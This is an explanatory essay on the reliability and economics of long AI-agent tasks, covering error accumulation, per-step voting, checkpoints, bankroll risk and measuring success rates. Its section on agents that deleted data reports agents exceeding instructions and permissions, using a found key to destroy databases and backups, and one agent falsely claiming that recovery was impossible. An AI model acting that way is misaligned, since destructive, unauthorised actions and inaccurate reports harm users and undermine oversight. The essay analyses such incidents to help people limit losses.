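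Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, did fit curves, using about 200,000 prompts, three models and eight repetitive tasks such as adding long numbers and reversing lists. In their model, small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that picks out relevant earlier text. The model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which an error can plausibly occur. When *q* is 2, accuracy on a task of length *c* is

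1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

The formula fitted most of the data well but failed completely on one task. A formula that assumes independent errors on each token fitted poorly. The table compares the first formula with a half-life curve and the logistic curve that passes through both of GPT-5's horizons.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate | Accumulating noise (*q* = 2) | Curve through GPT-5's horizons |
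|---|---|---|---|
| 1/70 | 99% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 1/4 | 84% | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 94% | 64% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% | 36% |
| 4 | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% |

The decline in success rate can therefore be steeper or gentler than an exponential one. When noise accumulates, the tool succeeds almost every time up to a certain task length, and then its success rate drops quickly. GPT-5 completes some long tasks, but it fails even very short ones more often than a half-life predicts.

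Both exponential declines and sudden drops occur in practice. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 agent runs and compared several shapes of decline for 36 combinations of model and task. A constant failure rate, which produces an exponential decline, fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, accuracy dropped after a threshold, and strong models were nearly perfect until they reached it.

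Models can even do worse on the early steps of a task when the task is longer. Zhao had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, repeatedly multiply a number by an entry from one list and add an entry from another. When the task had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573 of 800 runs. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

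Longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for the first model and about half of it for the second. The task is artificial, but the result suggests that giving a model only the information it needs for the current step can prevent some errors.

### Voting at every step

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts in a paper of 1956, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. The basic method is to make three copies of each operation, take the majority result, and continue from that. If each copy fails with probability *e*, independently, and the failed copies agree on the same wrong result, the majority is wrong with probability

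3*e*² − 2*e*³.

Taking a majority vote among three attempts at each step cuts an error rate of 1% per step to 0.03%, and raises the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake from 37% to 97%. This takes three times as many operations as a single run. Running the whole task three times and voting only at the end takes just as many operations but works much worse, because at least two of the three runs are right throughout only 30% of the time. Voting at each step removes a mistake before later steps can build on it.

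In von Neumann's machines, the part that counts the votes is unreliable too. If it reverses the result with probability *ε*, and its three inputs are each wrong with probability *e*, its output is wrong with probability

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*e*² − 2*e*³).

If *ε* is 1%, repeated rounds of voting hold the error rate at about 1.03%. If *ε* is 20%, the error rate climbs with every round and approaches 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. The threshold between the two cases is one sixth. Below it, voting can keep the error rate low however long the computation runs, but not lower than the error rate of the part that counts the final vote.

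With language models, ordinary software counts the votes and almost never makes a mistake, so the threshold for a choice between two answers is one half, as in Condorcet's theorem. Shared errors are the bigger danger. Suppose each copy errs on 1% of steps, and a fifth of those errors occur in all three copies at once. Voting can't correct these shared errors, so 0.2% of steps still fail. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 80%, and even unlimited votes would raise it only to 82%.

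### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that applies step-by-step voting to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

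MAKER calls a model separately for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so it doesn't grow as the puzzle goes on.

For each move, the system collects answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. If a vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the right answer wins with probability

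1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ].

This rule uses extra votes only where the answers disagree. If *p* is 99%, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%.

MAKER also discards answers that are too long or badly formatted and generates new ones instead of trying to repair them. In early tests, a model that had gone wrong tended to produce such answers. Error rates were around 0.1% for short answers but about 10% for those longer than roughly 700 tokens. Discarding the suspect answers made little difference to the average error rate, because few answers were so long, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

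MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error, using a required lead of three votes and GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Most moves needed three votes, though one needed 18 rounds. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had tested the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. A more expensive reasoning model would have raised the total cost, even if it never made a mistake.

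If one model call per move costs *c*, a task of *s* moves costs about

*csk*/(2*p* − 1),

plus the cost of discarded answers. The required lead *k* grows with the logarithm of *s*, so the total grows as *s* ln *s*. With an accuracy of 99% per move and a target of 95% for the whole task, 1,000 moves require a lead of three and a million moves a lead of four. A task 1,000 times as long therefore costs only about 1,300 times as much.

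Each piece of the task can contain several moves, as long as the model usually gets all of them right. For pieces of *m* moves, the cost is the expression above divided by *p*ᵐ⁻¹. At 99% accuracy per move, pieces of 10 moves add 9% to the cost, and pieces of 100 multiply it by 2.7. Pieces of 1,000 moves multiply it by 23,000, because the model hardly ever gets all 1,000 right.

### Why most work does not divide like this

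The Towers of Hanoi suits MAKER unusually well. A known strategy determines every move, and Meyerson and colleagues included it in every prompt. A few lines of text describe everything that matters about the current position. Each move has one right answer, so software can count matching votes. The error rate hardly changes as the number of disks increases. The strategy also made it easy to measure the model's accuracy beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues accept that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, but their aim was to test long sequences of model calls.

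Few of these conditions hold in office work or programming. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody can list the steps in advance, and a short summary of the current state may leave out a detail needed later. Two good paragraphs or programs rarely match word for word, so another model would have to decide which answers are equivalent, and it can make mistakes. Voting also can't correct a bad plan if every copy receives it in the prompt.

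Parts of such work may still divide well, such as copying figures from a thousand forms or converting many files to a new format. Elsewhere, testing the result may be more useful than taking a vote. Letting models discuss their answers isn't an obvious substitute. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as an example of how splitting a task and cross-checking the parts can bring errors close to zero, but excludes debates from its theory because models can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

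### Restarting or saving verified progress

A user who can recognise a failure may simply restart the task. Modern Descartes' *The Tyranny of the Flake Equation* (2024), an essay by a software engineer, describes a team's computing job that was four times as large as any it had run before. The team expected the job to finish within a day, but it took almost two weeks because each interruption sent it back to the beginning. The chance of an uninterrupted run shrinks exponentially with the length of the job, so the average number of runs needed grows exponentially.

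Saving progress at checkpoints means an error loses only the work done since the last one. The table gives the average number of steps a model must carry out if each succeeds 99% of the time. These averages are for a perfect check that adds no steps and runs either at the end of the task or after every ten steps.

| Steps in the task | Restart the whole task | Redo only the failed block |
|---|---|---|
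| 100 | 273 | 111 |
| 500 | 76,000 | 553 |
| 1,000 | 23 million | 1,106 |

Checks usually cost something, so a user shouldn't check after every step. Suppose a check costs as much as *C* steps, each step fails with probability *e*, and a block contains *b* steps. Following the approach in Modern Descartes, the average cost per step is about

exp(*eb*) + *C*/*b*,

which is lowest when *b*² exp(*eb*) = *C*/*e*. If *e* is 1% and a check costs as much as five steps, the best block length is about 20 steps. The task then costs 1.47 times as much as a single run without errors or checks. A cheaper check or a higher error rate makes shorter blocks worthwhile.

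A model's mistake may be harder to notice than a computer crash. If the check in the table missed 5% of faulty blocks, a 100-step task would end correctly 95% of the time and a 1,000-step task only 59% of the time. Missed errors compound just as uncorrected ones do, though much more slowly. Keeping several earlier checkpoints therefore helps, because the user can return to one made before the mistake. A checkpoint made after a bad plan preserves the plan, so starting from scratch may be better. Restoring saved files also can't undo actions such as sending an email.

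### When a model corrects itself

An agent could also look for its own mistakes as it works. Suppose it repairs 80% of its wrong steps but spoils a share *h* of the right ones. With an error rate of 1% before the review, the error rate afterwards is

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.99*h*.

The chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 74% if *h* is 0.1%, but falls to 30% if *h* is 1%. Because right steps are much more common than wrong ones, a low rate of false alarms can cancel out a high rate of successful repairs.

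Early experiments without outside feedback showed such losses. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to grade-school mathematics problems without telling it which ones were wrong. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round. Most of the original answers were correct, so the review had more chances to introduce errors than to fix them.

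Errors are hard to correct partly because models may overlook them in their own text. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the correction rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models were often able to correct errors they had left uncorrected. Models that reason at length now reconsider their answers unprompted, so the older results are a poor guide to how current models behave.

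Outside feedback makes correction easier because it shows that something is wrong, and sometimes where. A compiler reports the faulty line, and Lean rejects a step that doesn't follow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared about 30 failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with about 30 by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. But agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to find relevant information themselves.

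Mistakes left in the conversation can also cause new ones. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by giving models a simple running calculation and varying how many earlier answers in the conversation were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often a model got the next step wrong, even though the instructions supplied the plan and all the necessary facts. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in text, where one wrong key token leads to a fluent continuation consistent with the error.

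A user therefore has reason to return to the last verified checkpoint and remove the failed attempt from the conversation, keeping only a short note of what went wrong. Without the note, the tool may repeat the mistake. When feedback is exact, continuing from the failed attempt may take less work, as it could for Moalla and colleagues' system when Lean reported errors in an unfinished proof.

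## Losses that later gains cannot repair

Going back to a checkpoint repairs a mistake only if the checkpoint still exists and can restore everything the mistake damaged. A poker player has no checkpoints. Even a player who makes no mistakes can lose their whole bankroll, meaning all the money they have for playing, and then they can't play the later hands in which a positive edge would have paid off.

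### How a winning player goes broke

Suppose a player's results per 100 hands have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. A player who starts with a bankroll of *B* and never stops playing goes broke with a probability of about

exp(−2μ*B*/σ²).

Poker players call this the risk of ruin. For a player who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard deviation of 90, the risk is 29% with a bankroll of 1,000 big blinds, 8.5% with 2,000 and 0.7% with 4,000. Doubling the bankroll squares the probability. A player without an edge eventually goes broke no matter how large the bankroll is.

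William Chen derived the formula in *Bankroll Requirements* (Weideman, 1997), a newsgroup discussion. Suppose every bet wins or loses $1, the player wins each with probability *p*, and *x* is the chance of ever losing a bankroll of $1. The player loses it at once with probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise the player has $2 and must lose a dollar twice to go broke, so

*x* = (1 − *p*) + *px*².

If *p* is above one half, the solution is *x* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. Losing *B* dollars means losing one dollar *B* times, so its probability is *x*ᴮ. With a small average gain of *w* dollars per bet, *p* is (1 + *w*)/2 and *x*ᴮ is close to exp(−2*wB*), which is the general formula for a bet with a variance of about 1. Applying it to poker assumes that results over a long session are roughly normally distributed.

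With unlimited credit, the same winning player had a 4% chance of being behind after 100,000 hands. With a bankroll of 2,000 big blinds, the player has about an 8% chance of going broke at some point during those hands. This risk is higher because some players who go broke would have recovered if they could have kept playing. Weideman criticised a gambling textbook for overlooking this difference. For a player who wins an average of one bet an hour with a standard deviation of 10 bets, the textbook's method gave a bankroll of 225 bets for a 0.14% risk of going broke, while Weideman calculated 331. By Chen's formula, the risk with 225 bets is about 1.1%.

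Whether a loss is final can depend on who owns the thing at risk. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns about 89 points per trip on a direct route and 80 on a safe one. Each direct trip carries a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot. On average, a single robot would earn about 8,900 points on the direct route before it was destroyed, and it would pass that total on the safe route after 112 trips. But a company that can replace a robot for less than about 900 points should choose the direct route, because it earns 9 more points per trip and loses an average of one robot per 100 trips.

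### When each bet is a share of what is left

In the poker calculation, the player bets about the same amounts whether rich or poor. Results differ if each bet is a share of the player's current wealth. In the standard example, given in London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics*, a coin toss adds 50% to the player's wealth or removes 40%, with equal chances. The average result is a gain of 5% per toss, but a gain and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so typical wealth shrinks by about 5% per toss.

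After two rounds, $100 has become $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, but only one of the four results is above $100. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000 and the median is 52 cents. The average is high because a few players have enormous fortunes, while 86% of players have less than the $100 they started with.

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, compare this with repeating the toss for fixed amounts. If the player wins $50 or loses $40 each time, and can always afford to continue, 86% of players are ahead after 100 rounds. Peters and Gell-Mann criticise a decision theory textbook for advising people to repeat any game with a positive expected value as often as they can, on the grounds that their money is then bound to grow. That advice is right only when the amounts are fixed, not when they are shares of the player's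 wealth, though the two kinds of bet hardly differ when the stakes are tiny.

The bet is worth taking with a smaller stake. A player who bets a quarter of their wealth on each toss gains 12.5% or loses 10%, and typical wealth grows by about 0.6% per round.

### The Kelly fraction

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, was studying how quickly a gambler could get rich by using information from an unreliable communication channel. For a bet that wins or loses the amount staked, a player who stakes a share *f* of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + *f* with probability *p* and by 1 − *f* otherwise. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so the law of large numbers applies to the average logarithm, which is

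*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

This is largest where its slope is zero:

*p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 2*p* − 1.

A player who wins 55% of the time should therefore stake 10% of their money. That is a small stake for an edge that Silver calls "enormous" by gambling standards in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies* (2025). The table assumes a player who starts with $1,000 and makes 100 such bets.

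| Share staked on each bet | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,647 | $1,455 |
| 10% | $2,705 | $1,650 |
| 20% | $7,245 | $986 |
| 30% | $19,219 | $198 |
| 50% | $131,501 | $0.14 |

The larger the stake, the higher the average wealth, so someone who maximised expected money would bet everything every time and almost certainly end up with nothing. A player who stakes a very large share, but not everything, may still lose too much in a bad run to recover (Elm Wealth, 2016).

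Even a player who stakes the Kelly fraction has about a 50% chance of seeing their money halved at some point, according to the risk-of-ruin formula applied to the logarithm of wealth. Staking half as much reduces that chance to about one in eight and keeps three quarters of the growth rate. Smaller stakes also protect against an overestimated edge. If the true chance of winning is 52%, a player who stakes 10% of their money will slowly lose it.

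Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, counts extremely large bets among the Kelly rule's bad properties. For an even-money bet that wins 99% of the time, the rule is to stake 98% of one's capital. Few people would want to bet that much, since a single loss would leave them with only 2% of what they had.

### The dispute over repeated bets

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some colleagues a coin toss on which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused a single toss but was willing to take 100. Over 100 tosses, the expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money is about 1 in 2,300. Yet in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson called this choice a fallacy for anyone who maximises expected utility, which is the average of what each outcome is worth to the person rather than the average amount of money.

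His proof works backwards from the last toss. If the colleague would refuse a single toss no matter how much money he had, he would refuse the last one, so he would prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, he would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The proof requires that the person would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to, and Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying it more broadly. Most people mind a $100 loss less when they are richer. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds that this doesn't justify the colleague's choice. With one standard utility function, a person needs at least $401 to accept one toss and $1,103 to accept eleven. Eleven straight losses would take $1,100, and under that function being left with almost nothing is so bad that even a 1 in 2,048 chance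 of it matters. Other economists, including Stephen Ross, have described utility functions under which a person would refuse a bet once but accept it if it were repeated enough times.

Refusing the single toss may be the odd part of the story. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, anyone with more than $200 should accept the toss. So although the theorem is sound, it gives someone with ordinary savings a better reason to take one toss than to refuse a hundred.

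Samuelson also explained that the colleague should have asked for 100 tosses at a hundredth of the size, winning $2 or losing $1 each time. The expected gain would be the same $50 as for the single toss, but a loss would be very unlikely and could not exceed $100. An insurance company's owners become safer when more of them share the risk, not simply when the company insures more ships, since it can then lose more ships too. Similarly, splitting one risky job into a hundred small ones reduces the danger, but giving an agent a hundred jobs of the original size increases it.

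Peters and Gell-Mann reject expected utility as the starting point and propose maximising the rate at which one player's wealth grows over time. They argue that an expected value is an average over many parallel players, and one player can't collect the others' winnings. A process is ergodic if its average over time equals its average over many players. In the coin toss, the growth rate of wealth is ergodic but wealth itself isn't. Maximising that growth rate gives Kelly's answer without any assumption about psychology.

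Economists replied that their theory never needed ergodicity. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) point out that expected utility ranks choices by weighing their possible outcomes, which works even for a decision made only once. They also give an example in which the growth rule fails. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides the money by 1,000 every round, leaving less than a cent. The second multiplies it by ten with a probability of 99.99% and otherwise reduces it to practically nothing. That reduction is large enough to give the second process the worse average growth rate, even though it has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million and virtually everyone would prefer it.

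The example is extreme, but it shows that a long-run growth rate is a poor guide to results over three rounds. Expected value is similarly a poor guide to typical wealth after a hundred rounds.

*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) shows that in a standard investment problem the growth rule gives the same answer as expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. A more cautious investor would put less into the risky asset, but the growth rule can't account for that preference. Toda also complains that the approach has produced few testable predictions and doesn't say how someone should divide income between spending and saving over a lifetime. The London Mathematical Laboratory, where Peters works, now describes its approach as an interpretation of expected utility theory, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest.

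It makes little difference to a user of AI tools which approach is right. Under either one, a person would refuse to stake everything on the coin toss, and might also refuse a bet that makes money on average if the loss would be large compared with what they have.

### A rare accident at $50 a run

Suppose an AI agent saves $60 per run, but each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $50 per run, which leaves an average gain of $10. There is a 90% chance that the first hundred runs will pass without an accident, and if they do, the user will probably believe that the average gain is $60.

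If the tool saved only $10 each time it worked, it would lose an average of $40 per run, but the user would still have a 90% chance of being ahead after a hundred runs. Samuelson considered a rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave a person better off. Following it would mean using this tool, which is a good reason to reject the rule.

If the agent saves $60 per run, whether to use it depends on the user's reserves. A freelancer with $20,000 needs 500 accident-free runs before the reserve can cover one accident, and has a 39% chance of an accident before then. If the freelancer keeps using the agent indefinitely, the chance of going broke is about 77%. A company with $1 million has the same expected gain per run, but its chance of going broke is below 0.1%. Under Kelly's approach, each run lowers the expected growth of the user's wealth when the reserve is below about $160,000.

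### Agents that deleted data

The best-known early accident happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database although he had told it to change nothing. It reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a public post, and the company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

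In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, as Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox keeps earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes a message in which the agent blamed its "own carelessness". That message is weak evidence of what went wrong because it is also generated text.

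In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus, found an access key while working through the code of the startup PocketOS. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, it used the key to delete the company's live database and then the backups. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook another developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that backups restored only part of the data.

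Working on a copy doesn't always protect the original files. Cross describes a case from September 2026 in which a user told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project. The agent misread the boundaries between folders because of a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another, and deleted about 48,000 real files. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the account as an allegation. A person watching the screen would have had little chance to intervene in 103 seconds.

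*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security software vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The count can't show how likely such accidents are, because nobody knows how many harmless runs took place for each one. The individual cases are more useful for finding out which safeguards failed.

### Limiting what an agent can lose

Poker players limit their losses by bringing only part of their bankroll to the table. The equivalent for an agent is to limit what a single run can destroy. The table compares some safeguards for the agent that saves $60 per run. It assumes that:

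- a backup costs $1 per run and works 95% of the time, after which repairs cost $2,000;
- a person spends $10 worth of time per run approving every step, and catches 80% of accidents;
- restricted access exposes only $5,000 worth of data, but makes 5% of runs useless.

| Safeguard | Cost per run | Expected loss per run | Average gain per run | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50.00 | $10.00 | $50,000 |
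| Backup | $1 | $4.40 | $54.60 | $50,000 |
| Approval of every step | $10 | $10.00 | $40.00 | $50,000 |
| Restricted access | $3 | $5.00 | $52.00 | $5,000 |

The backup gives the highest average gain, and the company with $1 million should probably start there. The freelancer has more reason to restrict access, because the backup alone still leaves a 5% chance of a $50,000 loss over 1,000 runs. Restricting access limits the worst loss to an amount that $20,000 can cover.

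Backups require storage and time for testing, since a user who doesn't test a backup may discover that it's broken only after an accident. Restoring from a daily backup can still lose up to a day's work. The account that stores the backup also needs credentials that the agent can't find, a protection that PocketOS lacked.

Making actions reversible gives the user time to notice a mistake. An agent can move files to a trash folder instead of deleting them, save an email as a draft, or propose changes to a program on a separate branch. This uses some storage and delays the work until somebody empties the folder or sends the draft. This approach doesn't work for actions that take effect immediately outside the user's systems, such as a payment to a stranger.

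Restricting permissions is more reliable than telling the agent what not to do, since Lemkin's agent and the one that deleted 48,000 files both did damage despite explicit instructions. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it, even if it misunderstands the request. But the agent also can't do legitimate work that needs the missing permission, and somebody has to spend time deciding which permissions each job needs, which is presumably why so many users skip this step.

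A spending cap limits how much a user can lose, much as a poker player can lose only the chips on the table. A $200 prepaid card limits a bad purchase to $200, though it may also stop a good job halfway. The user needs a daily cap as well as a cap on each run, because one flaw can affect every run that day. With only a $200 cap per run, a hundred runs could still lose $20,000.

Human approval works best when it is limited to the few steps that nobody can undo. Suppose every run asks for approval ten times, and one run in 1,000 contains a single dangerous step. Then only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a person who has clicked "yes" thousands of times will probably click it again. If approval then catches 10% of accidents instead of 80%, it prevents $5 of losses per run on average but costs $10. Asking only before an irreversible step costs perhaps $1, and the request is unusual enough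 for the person to read it.

### When somebody else bears the loss

All these calculations assume that the person who gains from the tool also pays for its accidents. If a company's agent saves the company $45 per run but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing a customer $50,000, the two together lose an average of $5 per run. If the company doesn't have to compensate the customer, it still gains $45 per run and has a financial incentive to keep using the agent.

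Bankruptcy has a similar effect. A freelancer with $20,000 who causes a client a $50,000 loss can pay only $20,000 of it. If the chance of that loss is 1 in 1,000 per run, the freelancer's expected loss is $20 per run and the client's is $30. If each run also saves the freelancer $45, the freelancer comes out $25 ahead. People who can't pay for the accidents they cause may therefore have less financial reason to prevent them.

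The loss often falls on people who had no say in how the agent was set up. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season. The editors lost months of work, whether or not they had wanted an agent on the server.

The company can spread a rare loss over thousands of runs, but the customer who suffers it can't. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that an expected value matters to a member of a large group that shares its resources, and compensation or insurance creates that kind of sharing. Paying an extra $50 per run into a fund would cover the average cost of the $50,000 accidents, but the fund would also need a reserve in case several came early or one flaw hit many customers at once. Even then, money may not help a customer who has lost their only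 family photographs.

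## Measuring whether a tool pays over the long run

The size of such a fund depends on how often the agent causes an accident. Nobody knows that rate in advance, and the same is true of the success rate, the share of errors that go undetected and most of the other probabilities in these calculations. A user has to estimate them from a record of results, and can learn less from a short record than most people expect.

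### How many tasks a judgement needs

If a tool succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tasks, its measured success rate has a standard deviation of √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the measured rate. For a tool that succeeds on 16 of 20 tasks, the interval is 80% ± 18 percentage points, or 62% to 98%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 58% to 92%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many tasks.

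Twenty tasks can still be enough for some decisions. The 45-minute task needed a success rate of 24% to break even, and the whole interval lies far above that. Choosing between two good tools is much harder. The number of tasks that each tool must attempt is about

7.85 [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when the tools are equally good.

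| Success rates to tell apart | Tasks needed per tool |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 80% and 85% | 900 |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 |

A record without failures is also easy to overrate. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For example, a hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3%. One failure in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

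The agent that saved $60 per run but occasionally caused a $50,000 loss pays for itself only if accidents happen less than once in 833 runs. By the rule of three, a user would need about 2,500 runs without an accident to be confident of that. The agent's actual accident rate was 1 in 1,000, so it was worth using on average, but it had only an 8% chance of completing 2,500 runs without an accident. Most users of an agent like this therefore couldn't rely on a clean record to show that it pays, which is one more reason to limit the possible loss.

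### Related tasks and repeated runs

Tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together, which shrinks the real sample. The formula for the effective number of votes applies here too. Suppose a company tests a tool on 200 tasks, 20 from each of ten projects, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.2. The 200 tasks are worth

200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 42

independent ones. At a measured success rate of 80%, the uncertainty is 12 points either way, not the 5.5 points that a calculation with 200 tasks would suggest.

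Running each task many times makes this worse if the user counts every run as a new observation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of its 10,140 runs. The margin of error was 3.2 points, the same as for about 960 independent runs. It would have been about 1 point if all the runs had been independent. A user with a limited budget can therefore estimate an average more precisely by running more tasks than by repeating the same ones.

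*SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorization, supports this. Over five full runs of the benchmark on each of five models, a single run differed from the five-run mean by an average of 3 points, but the choice of scenarios added more uncertainty.

A tool's average success rate can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a version of GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time. About 24 went from pass to fail, and about as many went from fail to pass. The average predicts how many tasks will succeed, but measuring how reliable the tool is on a particular task requires repeated runs.

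### How poker researchers subtract luck

Poker researchers have dealt with small samples for decades, because matches between people and programs are slow and expensive. They found ways to learn more from each hand.

In *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, Billings and Kan illustrate the problem with two programs, one that always calls and one that always raises. Neither ever folds, so on average neither can beat the other. But over one stretch of 10,000 hands, one of them won, entirely by luck, more than 2,500 small bets (the basic betting unit in limit poker), a rate that would suggest enormous skill in a human player.

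Their remedy, DIVAT, scores decisions as well as money. After a hand, when all the cards are known, it calculates how much each of the player's decisions gained or lost compared with a sensible baseline betting strategy. A player with a strong hand should expect to lose money to a slightly stronger one, and DIVAT counts against the player only losses beyond what the baseline would have lost.

An earlier version, EVAT, compared each decision with the best choice for somebody who could see every card. It penalised a player for betting a strong pair of kings when the opponent had just drawn the one card that beat it. Billings and Kan found EVAT unreliable because the players had to decide without seeing every card. A reviewer makes the same mistake when they fault an AI tool for not using information that nobody gave it.

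In one contest between two poker programs, it would have taken about 7,260 hands to identify the better one with 95% confidence from winnings alone. Playing every deal twice with the seats swapped reduced that to about 870. Using DIVAT alone reduced it to about 1,200, and combining the two methods reduced it to 450.

Billings and Kan also used DIVAT to analyze a 7,030-hand match in which the professional Gautam Rao beat a program. They estimated that Rao's real advantage was less than a quarter of what one would infer from his winnings. Midway through the match, a heavy losing streak led Rao to stop, rethink and switch to a more patient style. The new style was better than his old one, even though the streak that prompted it was almost entirely bad luck.

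Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, took the subtraction further. Suppose a function *u* estimates how much a player can expect to win from any position. Each time chance intervenes, the method compares the estimate before the event with the estimate after it:

corrected result = winnings + Σ (expected *u* before the event − *u* after it).

If a lucky card raises a player's estimated winnings from $10 to $50, the correction subtracts $40. Good and bad surprises average out to zero, so the correction doesn't change the expected result even if *u* is a poor estimate. A better estimate removes more of the luck. AIVAT corrects for a program's own random choices in the same way, because the researchers know its strategy. It also accounts for the other cards the program could have held.

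In no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation per hand from 26 chips to 8, which cuts the number of hands needed more than tenfold. That would have helped in a seven-day match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico. The professionals won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin, but the result was on the edge of statistical significance. A later program, Pluribus, lost money overall in one experiment against professionals, but AIVAT showed that it had played better than they did.

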